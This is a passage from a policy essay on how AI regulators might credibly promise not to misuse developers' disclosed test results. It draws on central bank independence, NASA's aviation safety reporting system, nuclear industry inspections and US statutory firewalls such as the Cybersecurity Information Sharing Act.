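A government that cannot be trusted to keep inflation low may also break a promise to leave the central bank alone. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts between governments and central banks "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. Under Walsh's contract, the government has to penalise the banker for high inflation while it is enjoying the extra jobs that inflation brings. Similarly, a legislature frightened by a test result could change the law that protects an AI regulator.

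Giordani and Spagnolo (2001), in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, reply that political institutions can make such a change slow, unrewarding or impossible. They cite the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation. A treaty guarantees its independence, and every member state would have to agree to amend that treaty.

Slow lawmaking is a better protection than it may seem. Surprise inflation works only if it arrives before people adjust their wages. A government that spends a year passing a law to take over the central bank reveals its intentions, so it has little left to gain by the time it succeeds. Test results can also lose their value during a long debate, since developers often replace a model within months. But some results stay useful for longer, such as those that reveal a fault in a model thousands of companies still use, or show that a developer broke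 a rule two years ago.

American history gives some support to each side. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts how Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. Chief Justice John Roberts writes that Congress realised it "would have to tie its own hands", so it set up a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders. Two more national banks followed. Congress let the charter of the First Bank of the United States expire in 1811, and in 1832 President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank, which he could not control. The country then had no central bank until 1913. Roberts adds that Congress could still allow presidents to dismiss the Federal Reserve's governors at will.

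So McCallum is right that a later government can take independence away, but each of those two charters ran for twenty years. A developer mostly needs protection while a result could still hurt it, and that period is usually much shorter.

McCallum also argues, more encouragingly, that a central bank that is free to inflate does not have to do so. Its officials may understand that the public would come to expect inflation, and decide to keep it low while still responding to recessions. Similarly, a regulator could keep its promises simply because it understands how much disclosure it would lose by breaking them. Barro and Gordon attribute such restraint to concern for reputation. Restraint is difficult, though, because each official deciding whether to use a result faces one alarming model, while the loss of disclosure is distant and uncertain.

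### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

Since August 2025, President Trump has been testing the Federal Reserve's legal protection. Members of its Board of Governors serve 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". On 20 August 2025, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency published a letter accusing one governor, Lisa Cook, of mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the board. Less than half an hour later, Trump called on her to resign. On 25 August, he told her she was fired. No president had tried to fire a governor before. Cook denies the accusation and says Trump wants to force the Fed to cut interest rates. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued.

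On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court left that order in place by five votes to four. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports the Court's main holdings that courts may review a president's claim to have cause, that a governor must receive notice and a chance to respond, and that the for-cause protection is constitutional. The majority wanted "a substantial threshold" for cause but did not define it. Without one, Roberts wrote, any alleged misstep could become a pretext for removal, and governors would vote with this in mind. A threat of dismissal can therefore influence an official even if the president never carries it out.

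The same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court overruled a 91-year-old precedent and struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission. PBS News' *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) describes the Fed as the one important exception to a dramatic expansion of presidential power. According to the law firm Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), Congress can no longer shield the principal officers of executive agencies from removal by the president. Lower-ranking officials and civil servants may still have protection, though Jones Day expects presidents' lawyers to challenge that too.

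The Court spared the Fed because it saw the Fed as the successor to the First and Second Banks. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the justices may look for similar founding-era precedents when they consider other officials. No such precedent exists for testing AI models, so as the law stands, Congress probably could not give the head of a federal AI agency the protection that Cook has. Congress might have more freedom with specialised courts such as the Tax Court, whose judges the ruling in *Slaughter* did not cover.

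Even the Fed's protection is uncertain. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented in Cook's case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. Semafor's *Supreme Court punts on future Fed firings* noted that the majority had left open what would justify a dismissal. In August the White House told Cook that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. In October he set up a committee to investigate her and ordered her to attend a hearing at the White House, PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook in latest effort* (2026) reported.

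The committee consists of Trump's top economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, and two people he chose for other posts. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that on 17 November Cook's lawyer refused to let her appear in December, calling the committee a façade for a decision already made. Officials have threatened to hold the hearing without her. In 2025 the district court held that the accusation probably did not count as cause, because it concerned Cook's conduct before she joined the Fed. The Supreme Court left that question open.

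In mid-November Cook still held her seat, almost fifteen months after Trump announced that she was fired. Many AI test results would lose most of their value in that time, so a law that only delayed a president could be useful to developers. But the delay depended on a one-vote majority at the Supreme Court and on an official who was willing to fight her removal. Someone with less money or patience might have resigned when the president first demanded it.

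### Hidden breaches and the regulator's own temptation

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so a central bank that breaks its promise cannot hide the result. Walsh's contract depends on this, because it bases the central bank's reward only on inflation. It therefore works even when the central bank knows things about the economy that the government does not. But nobody publishes how often an AI regulator uses information in ways it promised not to, and a developer that loses a government contract may never find out that an old test result was the reason.

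Penalties therefore have to be much larger. In the game, a penalty of just over 10 is enough if every breach is discovered. If only one in twenty is discovered, the penalty must exceed 200. At that rate, the alarming result that makes wider use worth 400 requires a penalty above 7,400, far more than any official is likely to face.

Secrecy does less damage to Rogoff's remedy, since an official who dislikes breaking promises will dislike it even when no one would find out. But the public can use inflation figures to judge what kind of central banker it has, and developers would have much less evidence of a regulator's character.

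The larger problem is that independence protects officials from politicians, but the officials themselves may be tempted to break a limited-use promise. In the earlier invented example, the testing centre lowered a model's rating for federal buyers because its evaluators remembered a failed safeguard, not because a politician had asked them to. Complete independence would not have prevented this, and it would have made it harder for a minister to order the centre to keep its promise.

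Bibow argues in *Reflections on the Current Fashion for Central Bank Independence* that the usual case for independence is one-sided because it ignores the risks of giving central bankers as much discretion as possible. This is a secondary worry for a central bank, since its officials are supposed to be the people least tempted to inflate. It is a more serious worry for an AI regulator, because safety officials who hold an alarming result are among the people most tempted to use it.

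Independence would be more useful against a change of government. With a 0.25 chance of a new government that ignored the promise, the developer in the game could tolerate only a 0.2 chance that the present regulator would break it. If independence reduced the chance of such a government to 0.05, the developer could tolerate almost a 0.37 chance of a breach by the present regulator. An independent regulator could also refuse a White House request for a developer's file, but it could not stop other agencies from acting on what they learned elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did after Amazon's warning.

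An independent regulator also has to persuade the public that it is using its freedom well. Central banks do this by publishing their forecasts and meeting minutes. An AI regulator that promised to keep developers' results within a small team could publish far less, so outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had kept its promise or failed to act on a danger.

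## Separating the tester from the enforcer

Separating the tester from the enforcer means giving disclosed information to a body that cannot punish the people who disclosed it. A different body enforces the rules and does not see the files. An official who has an alarming result but cannot fine the developer or delay its launch has less opportunity to break a limited-use promise.

Separating a tester from the enforcer limits what the tester can do, but doesn't make it independent of people who can give it orders. A testing centre inside a ministry may be unable to punish anyone and still have to hand its results to a minister who can. The Federal Reserve is the opposite case. The law protects its governors from the president, but it both supervises banks and can fine them.

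For fifty years, American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a body separate from the regulator, an arrangement that exists because they did not trust a promise from the regulator itself.

### The regulator's own scheme

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that the airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning other pilots.

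The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in spring 1975. Pilots and controllers who reported a hazard promptly would escape discipline, unless the event involved a crime, an accident, recklessness, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The Air Line Pilots Association, the pilots' union, was sceptical and wanted a third party to handle the reports, according to an FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2008).

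The FAA had promised not to use reports against the people who filed them. But Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* says that people in aviation soon had misgivings about giving sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules. The FAA's programme received no reports in its first six months, according to Linda Connell in AOPA's *Safety through confidentiality*. Reynard, and later Connell, directed the scheme that replaced it.

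This looks like clear evidence that people will not disclose information if they doubt a limited-use promise, though the dates weaken it a little. The programme began around 1 May, and on 15 August the FAA agreed to hand the work to the space agency NASA, so for the last two and a half of those six months pilots may simply have been waiting for the new system. Connell was also describing events from several years before she joined NASA.

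NASA suited the role because it did research and had no power to regulate or punish pilots. It began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976.

### How NASA protects a report

A pilot's report to NASA includes a strip with the pilot's name and contact details. Staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. If it doesn't, an analyst may call the pilot with questions. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete the names of people and companies and anything that identifies the aircraft. In the public database, an airport may appear only as "ZZZ".

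The FAA receives what remains. It has agreed not to ask for anything that would identify a reporter, and NASA has agreed not to provide it. The FAA therefore usually cannot break its promise, because it does not know whom to punish.

In 1979 the FAA added a rule, 14 CFR 91.25, that bars it from using a report, "or information derived therefrom", in any enforcement action. The quoted phrase rules out derivative use, in which officials use a report as a lead and then rely on the other evidence they find. The FAA can still punish a pilot if it learns of the violation from another source. It can also use reports to redesign a confusing landing approach or change its procedures, which is the purpose of the scheme.

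Crimes and accidents fall outside the protection. Under the current terms, set out in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The FAA also receives both kinds, with the reporter's name attached. Reynard says NASA tells reporters when it forwards their reports.

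The rule limits how the FAA may use a report, which Reynard calls use immunity. The FAA also waives the penalty for the event itself, however the agency finds out about it, which Reynard calls transactional immunity. The waiver was broad at first, and when the FAA proposed to narrow it, opponents said the change would harm safety. The narrower version took effect on 1 July 1979.

The FAA may now still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's licence if four conditions hold:

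- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot filed the report within ten days of the event, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about the violation.

Reynard thought that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules. He thought a reporting scheme might work without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity. An AI regulator might likewise win developers' trust by promising not to use what they disclose against them, while remaining free to act on violations it discovers by other means.

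### What the number of reports proves

In its first three months, ASRS received 1,464 reports and issued 130 warnings about possible hazards (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1976). The FAA and others replied to 108 of the warnings and were acting on 70. By 1997, ASRS was receiving 32,000 reports a year (*The US Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1997). NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. The FAA says NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

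The early figures support the idea that it matters who receives a report. NASA received more than a thousand reports in a few months from pilots who had apparently sent none to the FAA. But NASA also removed the pilots' names, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from separation and how much from anonymity.

Pilots also have a reason to file that is unrelated to trust, because filling in a form can protect a pilot who may have broken a rule from a penalty. This protection cannot explain every report, since Connell says about 42% of them don't involve infractions. The narrowing of the waiver in 1979 weakened the protection, yet the number of reports grew over the following decades. This is some further evidence that pilots have other reasons to file, though yearly figures from either side of the change would be a better test.

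The later growth in reports is weaker evidence because airlines fly more than they did in 1976, people can now file online, and the forms cover groups such as drone operators. The number of reports also doesn't show how many hazards went unreported, or whether those were the worst ones. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. NASA accepts that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

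ASRS is separate from the FAA but not fully independent of it, because the FAA pays for it. Connell said in 2018 that its funding had been flat since 1997, although the number of reports set a new record every year. The FAA cannot see who filed a report, but it can influence how many reports NASA can afford to study.

### Why AI is a harder case

Pilots often report hazards that many other pilots also face, such as an ambiguous instruction. The FAA can correct the instruction without knowing who misunderstood it. But a dangerous AI model belongs to one company, and whoever repairs it must know which model it is. An AI tester would therefore have to protect developers mainly by controlling who sees the information they disclose.

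The FAA also has other ways to catch violations, so it can enforce its rules without NASA's reports. An AI regulator that relied on developers' disclosures for most of its evidence would lose much more by separating itself from the tester. It would need its own inspections or compulsory reports.

The tester must also have no other job in which it could use the information. NASA wanted pilots' reports for research into human error, so it had no reason to act against a particular pilot. The US testing centre does not meet this condition because it also works for federal buyers.

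### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The nuclear industry is closer to AI because it has a few well-known companies. US nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Its teams inspect plants, grade them confidentially and tell other operators what went wrong. Only the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission can fine an operator or order a plant to shut down.

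INPO cannot hide which plant it has graded, so it relies on confidentiality and pressure from other companies. Operators' chief executives learn one another's grades, and they know that a serious accident at one plant would threaten the whole industry. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

INPO gave the Commission some of its reports on condition that the Commission would not release them without INPO's consent. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, requested the reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992), a federal appeals court ruled seven to four that the Commission could withhold them. It held that commercial information a company gives the government voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public.

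Critical Mass argued that the Commission could have compelled INPO to provide the reports, and that agencies and companies could use voluntary arrangements to escape public scrutiny. The court replied that the Act does not require agencies to use their powers in whatever way makes the most information public. The majority also worried that companies would stop volunteering information if the government released it.

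AI developers who voluntarily give the government test results could make the same argument against public release. But the ruling only protected the confidentiality of INPO's reports. It did not limit how the Commission itself could use them.

### The bodies that test AI models

| Body | Can it punish the people it learns about? | Who else has influence over it? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | No | The FAA funds it but cannot see reporters' names |
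| INPO | No | The nuclear operators it inspects |
| CAISSI (US) | No | The Commerce Department and, reportedly, a White House office |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | No | The ministry it belongs to |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, as part of the European Commission | The rest of the Commission |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | No | The companies, which control their access |

The US centre cannot fine a developer, subpoena its records or block a release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* adds that no federal agency or AI company has to listen to the centre. The centre appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department restricted it in June, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision.

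The tester's results apparently did not lead to the restriction, which might reassure a developer. But no published rule separated the centre from the officials who control exports, and both belong to the same department and report to the same secretary.

Later in June, administration officials told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations of models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that this was a pause while agencies carried out the president's June executive order. By early November the centre had not resumed publishing. The pause spares developers some public embarrassment, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what the centre has learned or to notice when officials act on it.

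Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd pointed out that the executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the government's classified assessments with developers. A developer that agreed to a test so that it could fix its model's faults might therefore not learn what the government found.

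The centre's directors have not lasted long either. In April the White House removed the new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer reports that this was partly because of hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director.

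In October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. Reuters relayed that they would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. On 8 November, ABC News carried an Associated Press report that an unspecified White House office would now oversee the centre informally. Two anonymous former officials said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report to that office.

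Nobody has reported that test results have led to a restriction through this route, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. But concerns at Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices led to the June request that OpenAI limit the launch of GPT-5.6. If the testers report to the same two officials, separating testing from enforcement means little in practice, even though the centre's legal powers have not changed.

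There is a reasonable case for the move. Some people told the Associated Press that it could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House was already deciding which models to restrict, and it would probably decide better with advice from its own testers than after an alarming phone call from another company. But the move has these advantages because it brings the tester closer to the people who can act, and that closeness makes it harder for developers to believe a limited-use promise.

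Congress may change the arrangement through the AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee advanced in June. The bill would establish the centre in law and require a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered placing it in the Energy, Defense or State Department, according to Transformer, partly because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting growth could conflict with safety. A legal basis would make the centre harder to abolish, but it would not by itself stop test results from reaching officials who can restrict a model. Moving the centre to the Defense Department might bring the results closer to an agency with many uses for them.

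### Britain and the European Union

The UK AI Security Institute also lacks regulatory powers and sits inside a ministry. It has close ties to the rest of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and Transformer reports that the institute's interim director was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

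These ties do not appear to have deterred developers. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that the US centre found. The institute has almost six times the centre's funding and more than three times its staff, which may explain much of the difference. American developers may also worry less about the British government because it cannot stop them from releasing a model in the United States. Their cooperation with the institute is therefore weak evidence that a tester inside a ministry can make a credible promise to companies that the same government regulates.

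The EU has mostly rejected separation. The AI Office evaluates general-purpose models, helps enforce the law on them, and receives developers' incident reports. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues note in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) that a company that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model reports serious incidents to the AI Office rather than to national authorities.

The Commission both tests models and enforces the AI Act, so officials who understand a test can also decide whether a fine makes sense, and nobody has to persuade a second agency that the danger is real. Because the Commission can compel developers to cooperate, it depends less on their trust, but it still cannot easily make them test thoroughly. The Act lets it appoint independent experts to run evaluations, but they work on the Commission's behalf, so appointing them may improve the tests without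 separating the tester from the enforcer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A private group cannot fine anyone. In October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements that let four groups, including METR, publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

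These evaluators can see more than a government tester who visits for a few weeks, and a developer may be more open with them because they cannot restrict its model. But they depend on the developer for access. An evaluator might worry about losing the next agreement if it publishes a damaging report, so the public has to trust it to report bad results in full.

Embedded evaluators also cannot guarantee that governments won't use what they find. Officials can read anything the evaluators publish, and an authority with the power to demand documents might demand their notes. For protection, a developer needs either a legal limit on how the authority can use the notes or an agreement that the most sensitive files stay on the developer's own computers. Keeping the files there would make it harder for outsiders to check the evaluators' conclusions.

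### When the tester finds a danger it cannot stop

The main objection to separation is that a tester may discover a serious danger and be unable to do anything about it. In the nuclear industry, INPO spent years criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania but could not force it to change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's criticism helped push out the operating company's top executives the following year, so peer pressure had some effect, but it was slow.

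The usual reply is that a separate tester can have a duty to refer certain findings to a body that can act. NASA already does this with reports of crimes and accidents. Many other dangers need no referral, because NASA can remove the names from an urgent report and warn the FAA about the hazard. An AI tester could similarly warn banks and hospitals about a new kind of attack without naming the model that carried it out.

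A referral duty is harder to define for AI than for aviation, where an accident has already happened and the law defines what counts as one. An AI evaluation often produces only a forecast, for example that a model could help an attacker if its safeguards failed. If the duty covers every result that worries an official, the tester will refer almost anything. The duty has to specify in advance which findings must be referred, in terms that two competent evaluators would usually apply in the same way. It also has to name a recipient with clear legal powers. The United States may not have one, given the doubts about its use of export controls in June.

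The duty can be broad enough to catch real emergencies. Suppose a separate tester must refer one bad result in five, and each of the others has a 0.1 chance of reaching an enforcer anyway. If enforcers use everything that reaches them, the total chance of wider use is 0.28 (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1). That is below the limit of 0.4 in the simple game described earlier, so the developer shares its results. If closer ties between the tester and the White House raised the chance of a leak to 0.3, the total would be 0.44, and the developer would withhold its results even though the referral duty had not changed.

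## Laws that restrict how disclosed information is used

Keeping test results in a separate body protects a developer only until someone passes them on. After that, the developer needs a rule that applies to whoever holds the information. A legislature can provide one with a statutory firewall, which bars officials from using disclosed information for named purposes or passing it to named bodies. The rule that stops the FAA from building a case on a pilot's report to NASA is a short example. The United States has longer ones for cyber threats, critical infrastructure, census answers and tax returns, and most of them have gaps that are visible only on a close reading.

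### Seven questions to ask of a firewall

A developer's lawyer would want to know:

- Whom does the law bind? A rule for one agency leaves every other agency free.
- Which uses does it bar? A law can list forbidden uses, or it can list the permitted ones and bar the rest. The second method is stronger, because officials cannot escape it by finding a use the legislature forgot.
- Does it cover derivative use, or only the disclosed material itself?
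- Can courts, journalists or people suing the developer obtain the material?
- What happens to an official who breaks the rule?
- What are the exceptions?
- When does the law expire, and does information disclosed before that date stay protected?

Derivative use, in which a regulator uses a disclosure to find other evidence, is an easy gap to overlook. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that a safeguard fails when requests arrive in a rare language. A law that protects only the report would not stop the regulator from ordering a routine inspection, testing that language, and fining the developer based on the inspectors' findings alone.

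American criminal law shows how much it takes to enforce a limit on the use of disclosed information. Prosecutors can compel a witness to give self-incriminating testimony, but they may not then use it, or anything derived from it, against the witness. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who later prosecute that witness must prove that their evidence came from a source independent of the testimony. In 1990 an appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House aide, because his televised testimony to Congress, given under immunity, might have influenced witnesses at his trial.

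A rule that strict would worry any AI regulator. A developer that expected an investigation could disclose everything it knew, and the regulator would have to prove that it had learned each fact another way.

### How much a breach must cost

In the simple game set out earlier, keeping the promise is worth 30 to the regulator in the ordinary case and wider use is worth 40, so a legal penalty of just over 10 is enough to make the regulator keep its promise. The same penalty would be too small in the alarming case, where wider use is worth 400.

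A law can also deter wider use without punishing anyone, by having courts strike down fines and restrictions that rest on barred information. Suppose a regulator gains nothing when a court strikes down its action. In the ordinary case, the regulator keeps its promise if courts stop more than a quarter of breaches, since three-quarters of 40 is 30. In the alarming case, courts would have to stop more than 92.5%.

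Courts are unlikely to stop a regulator from misusing disclosed information in an emergency. Judges hesitate to overrule officials who say that lives are at risk, and a restriction on a new model can achieve its purpose before a judge hears the case. The June export controls on Anthropic's models, for example, lasted only 18 days. A fine is easier to stop, because the developer can usually challenge it before paying.

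### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with the government and one another. The law covers "cyber threat indicators", such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique, and the measures companies take against them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), limits on how the government would use the information were among lawmakers' main concerns in 2015.

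The Act has a closed list of permitted uses. Under section 1504 of title 6 of the U.S. Code, federal agencies and their staff may use what companies share "solely for" these purposes:

- protecting computer systems, which the Act calls a cybersecurity purpose
- identifying a threat or a security weakness
- responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm
- protecting children from serious threats
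- preventing or prosecuting crimes that arise from those specific threats, along with fraud, hacking, espionage and theft of trade secrets

A separate clause bars federal, state, tribal and local governments from using the information to regulate "the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity", expressly including through enforcement actions. This is close to what an AI developer would want, but officials may still use the information to help write or carry out cybersecurity regulations, so a company's report can lead to stricter rules for the whole industry.

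The word "lawful" weakens the protection. If an indicator shows that a company broke a rule, a regulator can argue that the activity was unlawful, so the clause does not apply. The company could reply that a fine for past conduct is not on the list of permitted uses.

The first permitted purpose is also very broad. Even if the failed safeguard in the earlier invented example had counted as a threat indicator, the Act might well have let the testing centre mark the model down for federal buyers, because warning buyers about a weakness helps protect their systems and advising on purchases is not regulation. The Act bars agencies from requiring a company to share indicators as a condition of a contract, but that ban does not cover how agencies use indicators they already have.

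The Act is weak on derivative use. Section 1507, as printed in the U.S. Code (2024), lets agencies use other lawful disclosures even when they duplicate what a company shared under the Act. It also leaves in place every other legal duty to give the government information. An official who learns of a fault from an indicator can therefore look for another lawful way to get the same facts. A company could argue that following a lead is itself a use, since the Act bars every use that is not on its list.

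Under the Act, agencies must withhold shared information from anyone who requests it under freedom of information laws, and sharing it does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Courts must dismiss lawsuits against a company for sharing information in the way the Act allows, but a customer harmed by the underlying weakness can still sue over that weakness.

The Act sets no fine or prison term for officials who break these rules. It required the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security to write procedures that include audits and "appropriate sanctions" for staff who knowingly and wilfully do something unauthorised. A developer would have to read those procedures to estimate the penalty for a breach.

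The Act also requires the Department of Homeland Security to share indicators widely rather than keep them within a small group. They must pass automatically, in real time, to a set of federal bodies that includes the Commerce, Defense and Justice departments. This is the opposite of separating a tester from an enforcer. Congress wanted every defender to see a new attack immediately and relied on the use restriction to protect the companies. Its one concession to distrust was to bar the president from choosing the Defense Department or the NSA to run a second portal for companies' reports. Executive Order 14409, by contrast, gives the NSA's director a central role in assessing AI models.

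The Act's ban on regulatory use protects any company, including those that shared nothing, so it might have protected Anthropic after Amazon's warning about Fable 5 in June 2026. If Amazon had submitted the jailbreak as a threat indicator, Anthropic could have argued that officials may not use it to restrict a lawful product. But nobody has reported that Amazon invoked the Act, and a phone call from a chief executive to the Treasury secretary would be an unusual way to do so. It is also doubtful that a method of bypassing an AI model's safeguards counts as a threat indicator. Finally, section 1507 leaves agencies' authority to protect national security unchanged, and officials said they were using that authority.

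### The lapse of 2025

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life, and it expired on 30 September 2025. On 12 November lawmakers extended it to 30 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) advised companies to prepare for another lapse, and the Act did lapse again for a few days. On 3 February the president signed a spending bill that renewed it until 30 September 2026, retroactive to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

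Hardly anyone in Congress opposes the use restriction. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long-term renewal supported by both parties. Paul chairs the committee responsible for the Act and wants the renewal to come with a ban on government pressure on social media companies. The committee's senior Democrat, Gary Peters, has accused Paul of confusing the Act with the cybersecurity agency CISA, which has the same initials. A developer relying on a law with an expiry date therefore has to predict whether disputes unrelated to its disclosures will block renewal.

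The House version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). On 1 November, 35 business groups asked negotiators to adopt the House text. They argued that AI systems now exploit weaknesses so quickly that defenders need legal certainty about sharing information.

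Section 1510, a savings clause, limits the damage from a lapse by keeping the Act's rules in force for information that the government obtained before the expiry date. Suppose that in the game a firewall works perfectly while it lasts, but the developer sees a 0.5 chance that it will lapse while a bad result is still useful, and expects the regulator to use the result as soon as it can. Without a savings clause, the chance of wider use is 0.5, above the developer's limit of 0.4, so the developer withholds the result. With the clause, the chance is zero and the developer shares the result. The clause does not cover results disclosed after the lapse, though Congress's retroactive renewal in February protected companies that had shared information during the lapse.

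The lapses are also a rough natural experiment. If companies share information because the law limits its use, they should have shared less when the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service warned in May 2026 that companies might share less. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat information, told Roll Call in October that he had not seen "too much change", but he thought the uncertainty might have deterred new organisations from starting to share.

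That is one man's impression, formed mostly during short extensions, and his members had already chosen to share. Consistent with it, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) notes that repeated renewals make long-term planning difficult. Companies with systems and agreements in place may keep sharing during a lapse, while those still deciding whether to share wait. Most AI developers are still deciding, since their arrangements with governments are only a few years old.

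Some evidence suggests that officials respect the Act's limits. The Congressional Research Service reports that recent reviews by inspectors general found no sharing of personal information in violation of the Act. Those findings concern privacy and do not show whether a regulator ever acted on an indicator when it should not have.

### Critical infrastructure and the word "directly"

A 2002 law protects information that companies volunteer about weak points in power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure. The president had proposed only to exempt this information from public records requests. A House committee went much further and added some of the protections industry had asked for, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003).

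The result, section 673 of title 6 of the U.S. Code (2024), allows federal officials to use the information only for the law's own purposes, which concern infrastructure security, except that they may also use it in criminal investigations and give it to Congress or its auditors. State and local governments may use it only to protect infrastructure or pursue crimes. Without the company's written consent, no agency or private party may use information it submitted in good faith "directly" in a civil lawsuit.

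The word "directly" appears to leave room for derivative use in civil cases. The section also lets anyone obtain the same information by another lawful route and use it in any lawful way. An agency that reads about a faulty valve could therefore send an inspector to look at it.

To get the protection, a company must mark documents with a statement that it submits them voluntarily and expects protection. If it briefs officials orally, it must follow up in writing within a reasonable time. AI developers communicate much of what they tell governments in briefings and calls, so a rule like this would leave that information unprotected if they neglected to follow up.

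The law punishes disclosure more clearly than misuse. An official who knowingly reveals protected information faces a fine, up to a year in prison and dismissal. The section sets no penalty for an official who uses the information for a forbidden purpose without revealing it, and under section 674 the law gives companies no right to sue. In the game, the regulator is tempted to use the result, so a penalty for leaking it would not change the regulator's choice.

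The protection applies to submissions to the Department of Homeland Security, so it does not cover test results that an AI developer gives to the Commerce Department's testing centre. It also excludes information that a company submits, or an agency relies on, as a basis for licensing decisions. The Center for American Progress has called the administration's handling of AI models in 2026 a de facto licensing system. If a court agreed, a developer could lose this kind of protection when officials used its test results to decide whether it could release a model.

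This law has no expiry date. It has stood since 2002 while the broader 2015 Act has lapsed twice.

### A firewall for compulsory reports

Laws that require companies to report information can also limit how it is used. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to CISA. The law bars federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating a company on the basis of information they obtained "solely" through its report. As under the 2015 Act, the reports can still be used to inform new regulations and help solve crimes.

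Under an unusual exception to the ban, a regulator may use the reports for enforcement if it lets companies meet its own reporting rules by filing with CISA. A company can then file once instead of twice, but it loses the ban's protection against that regulator.

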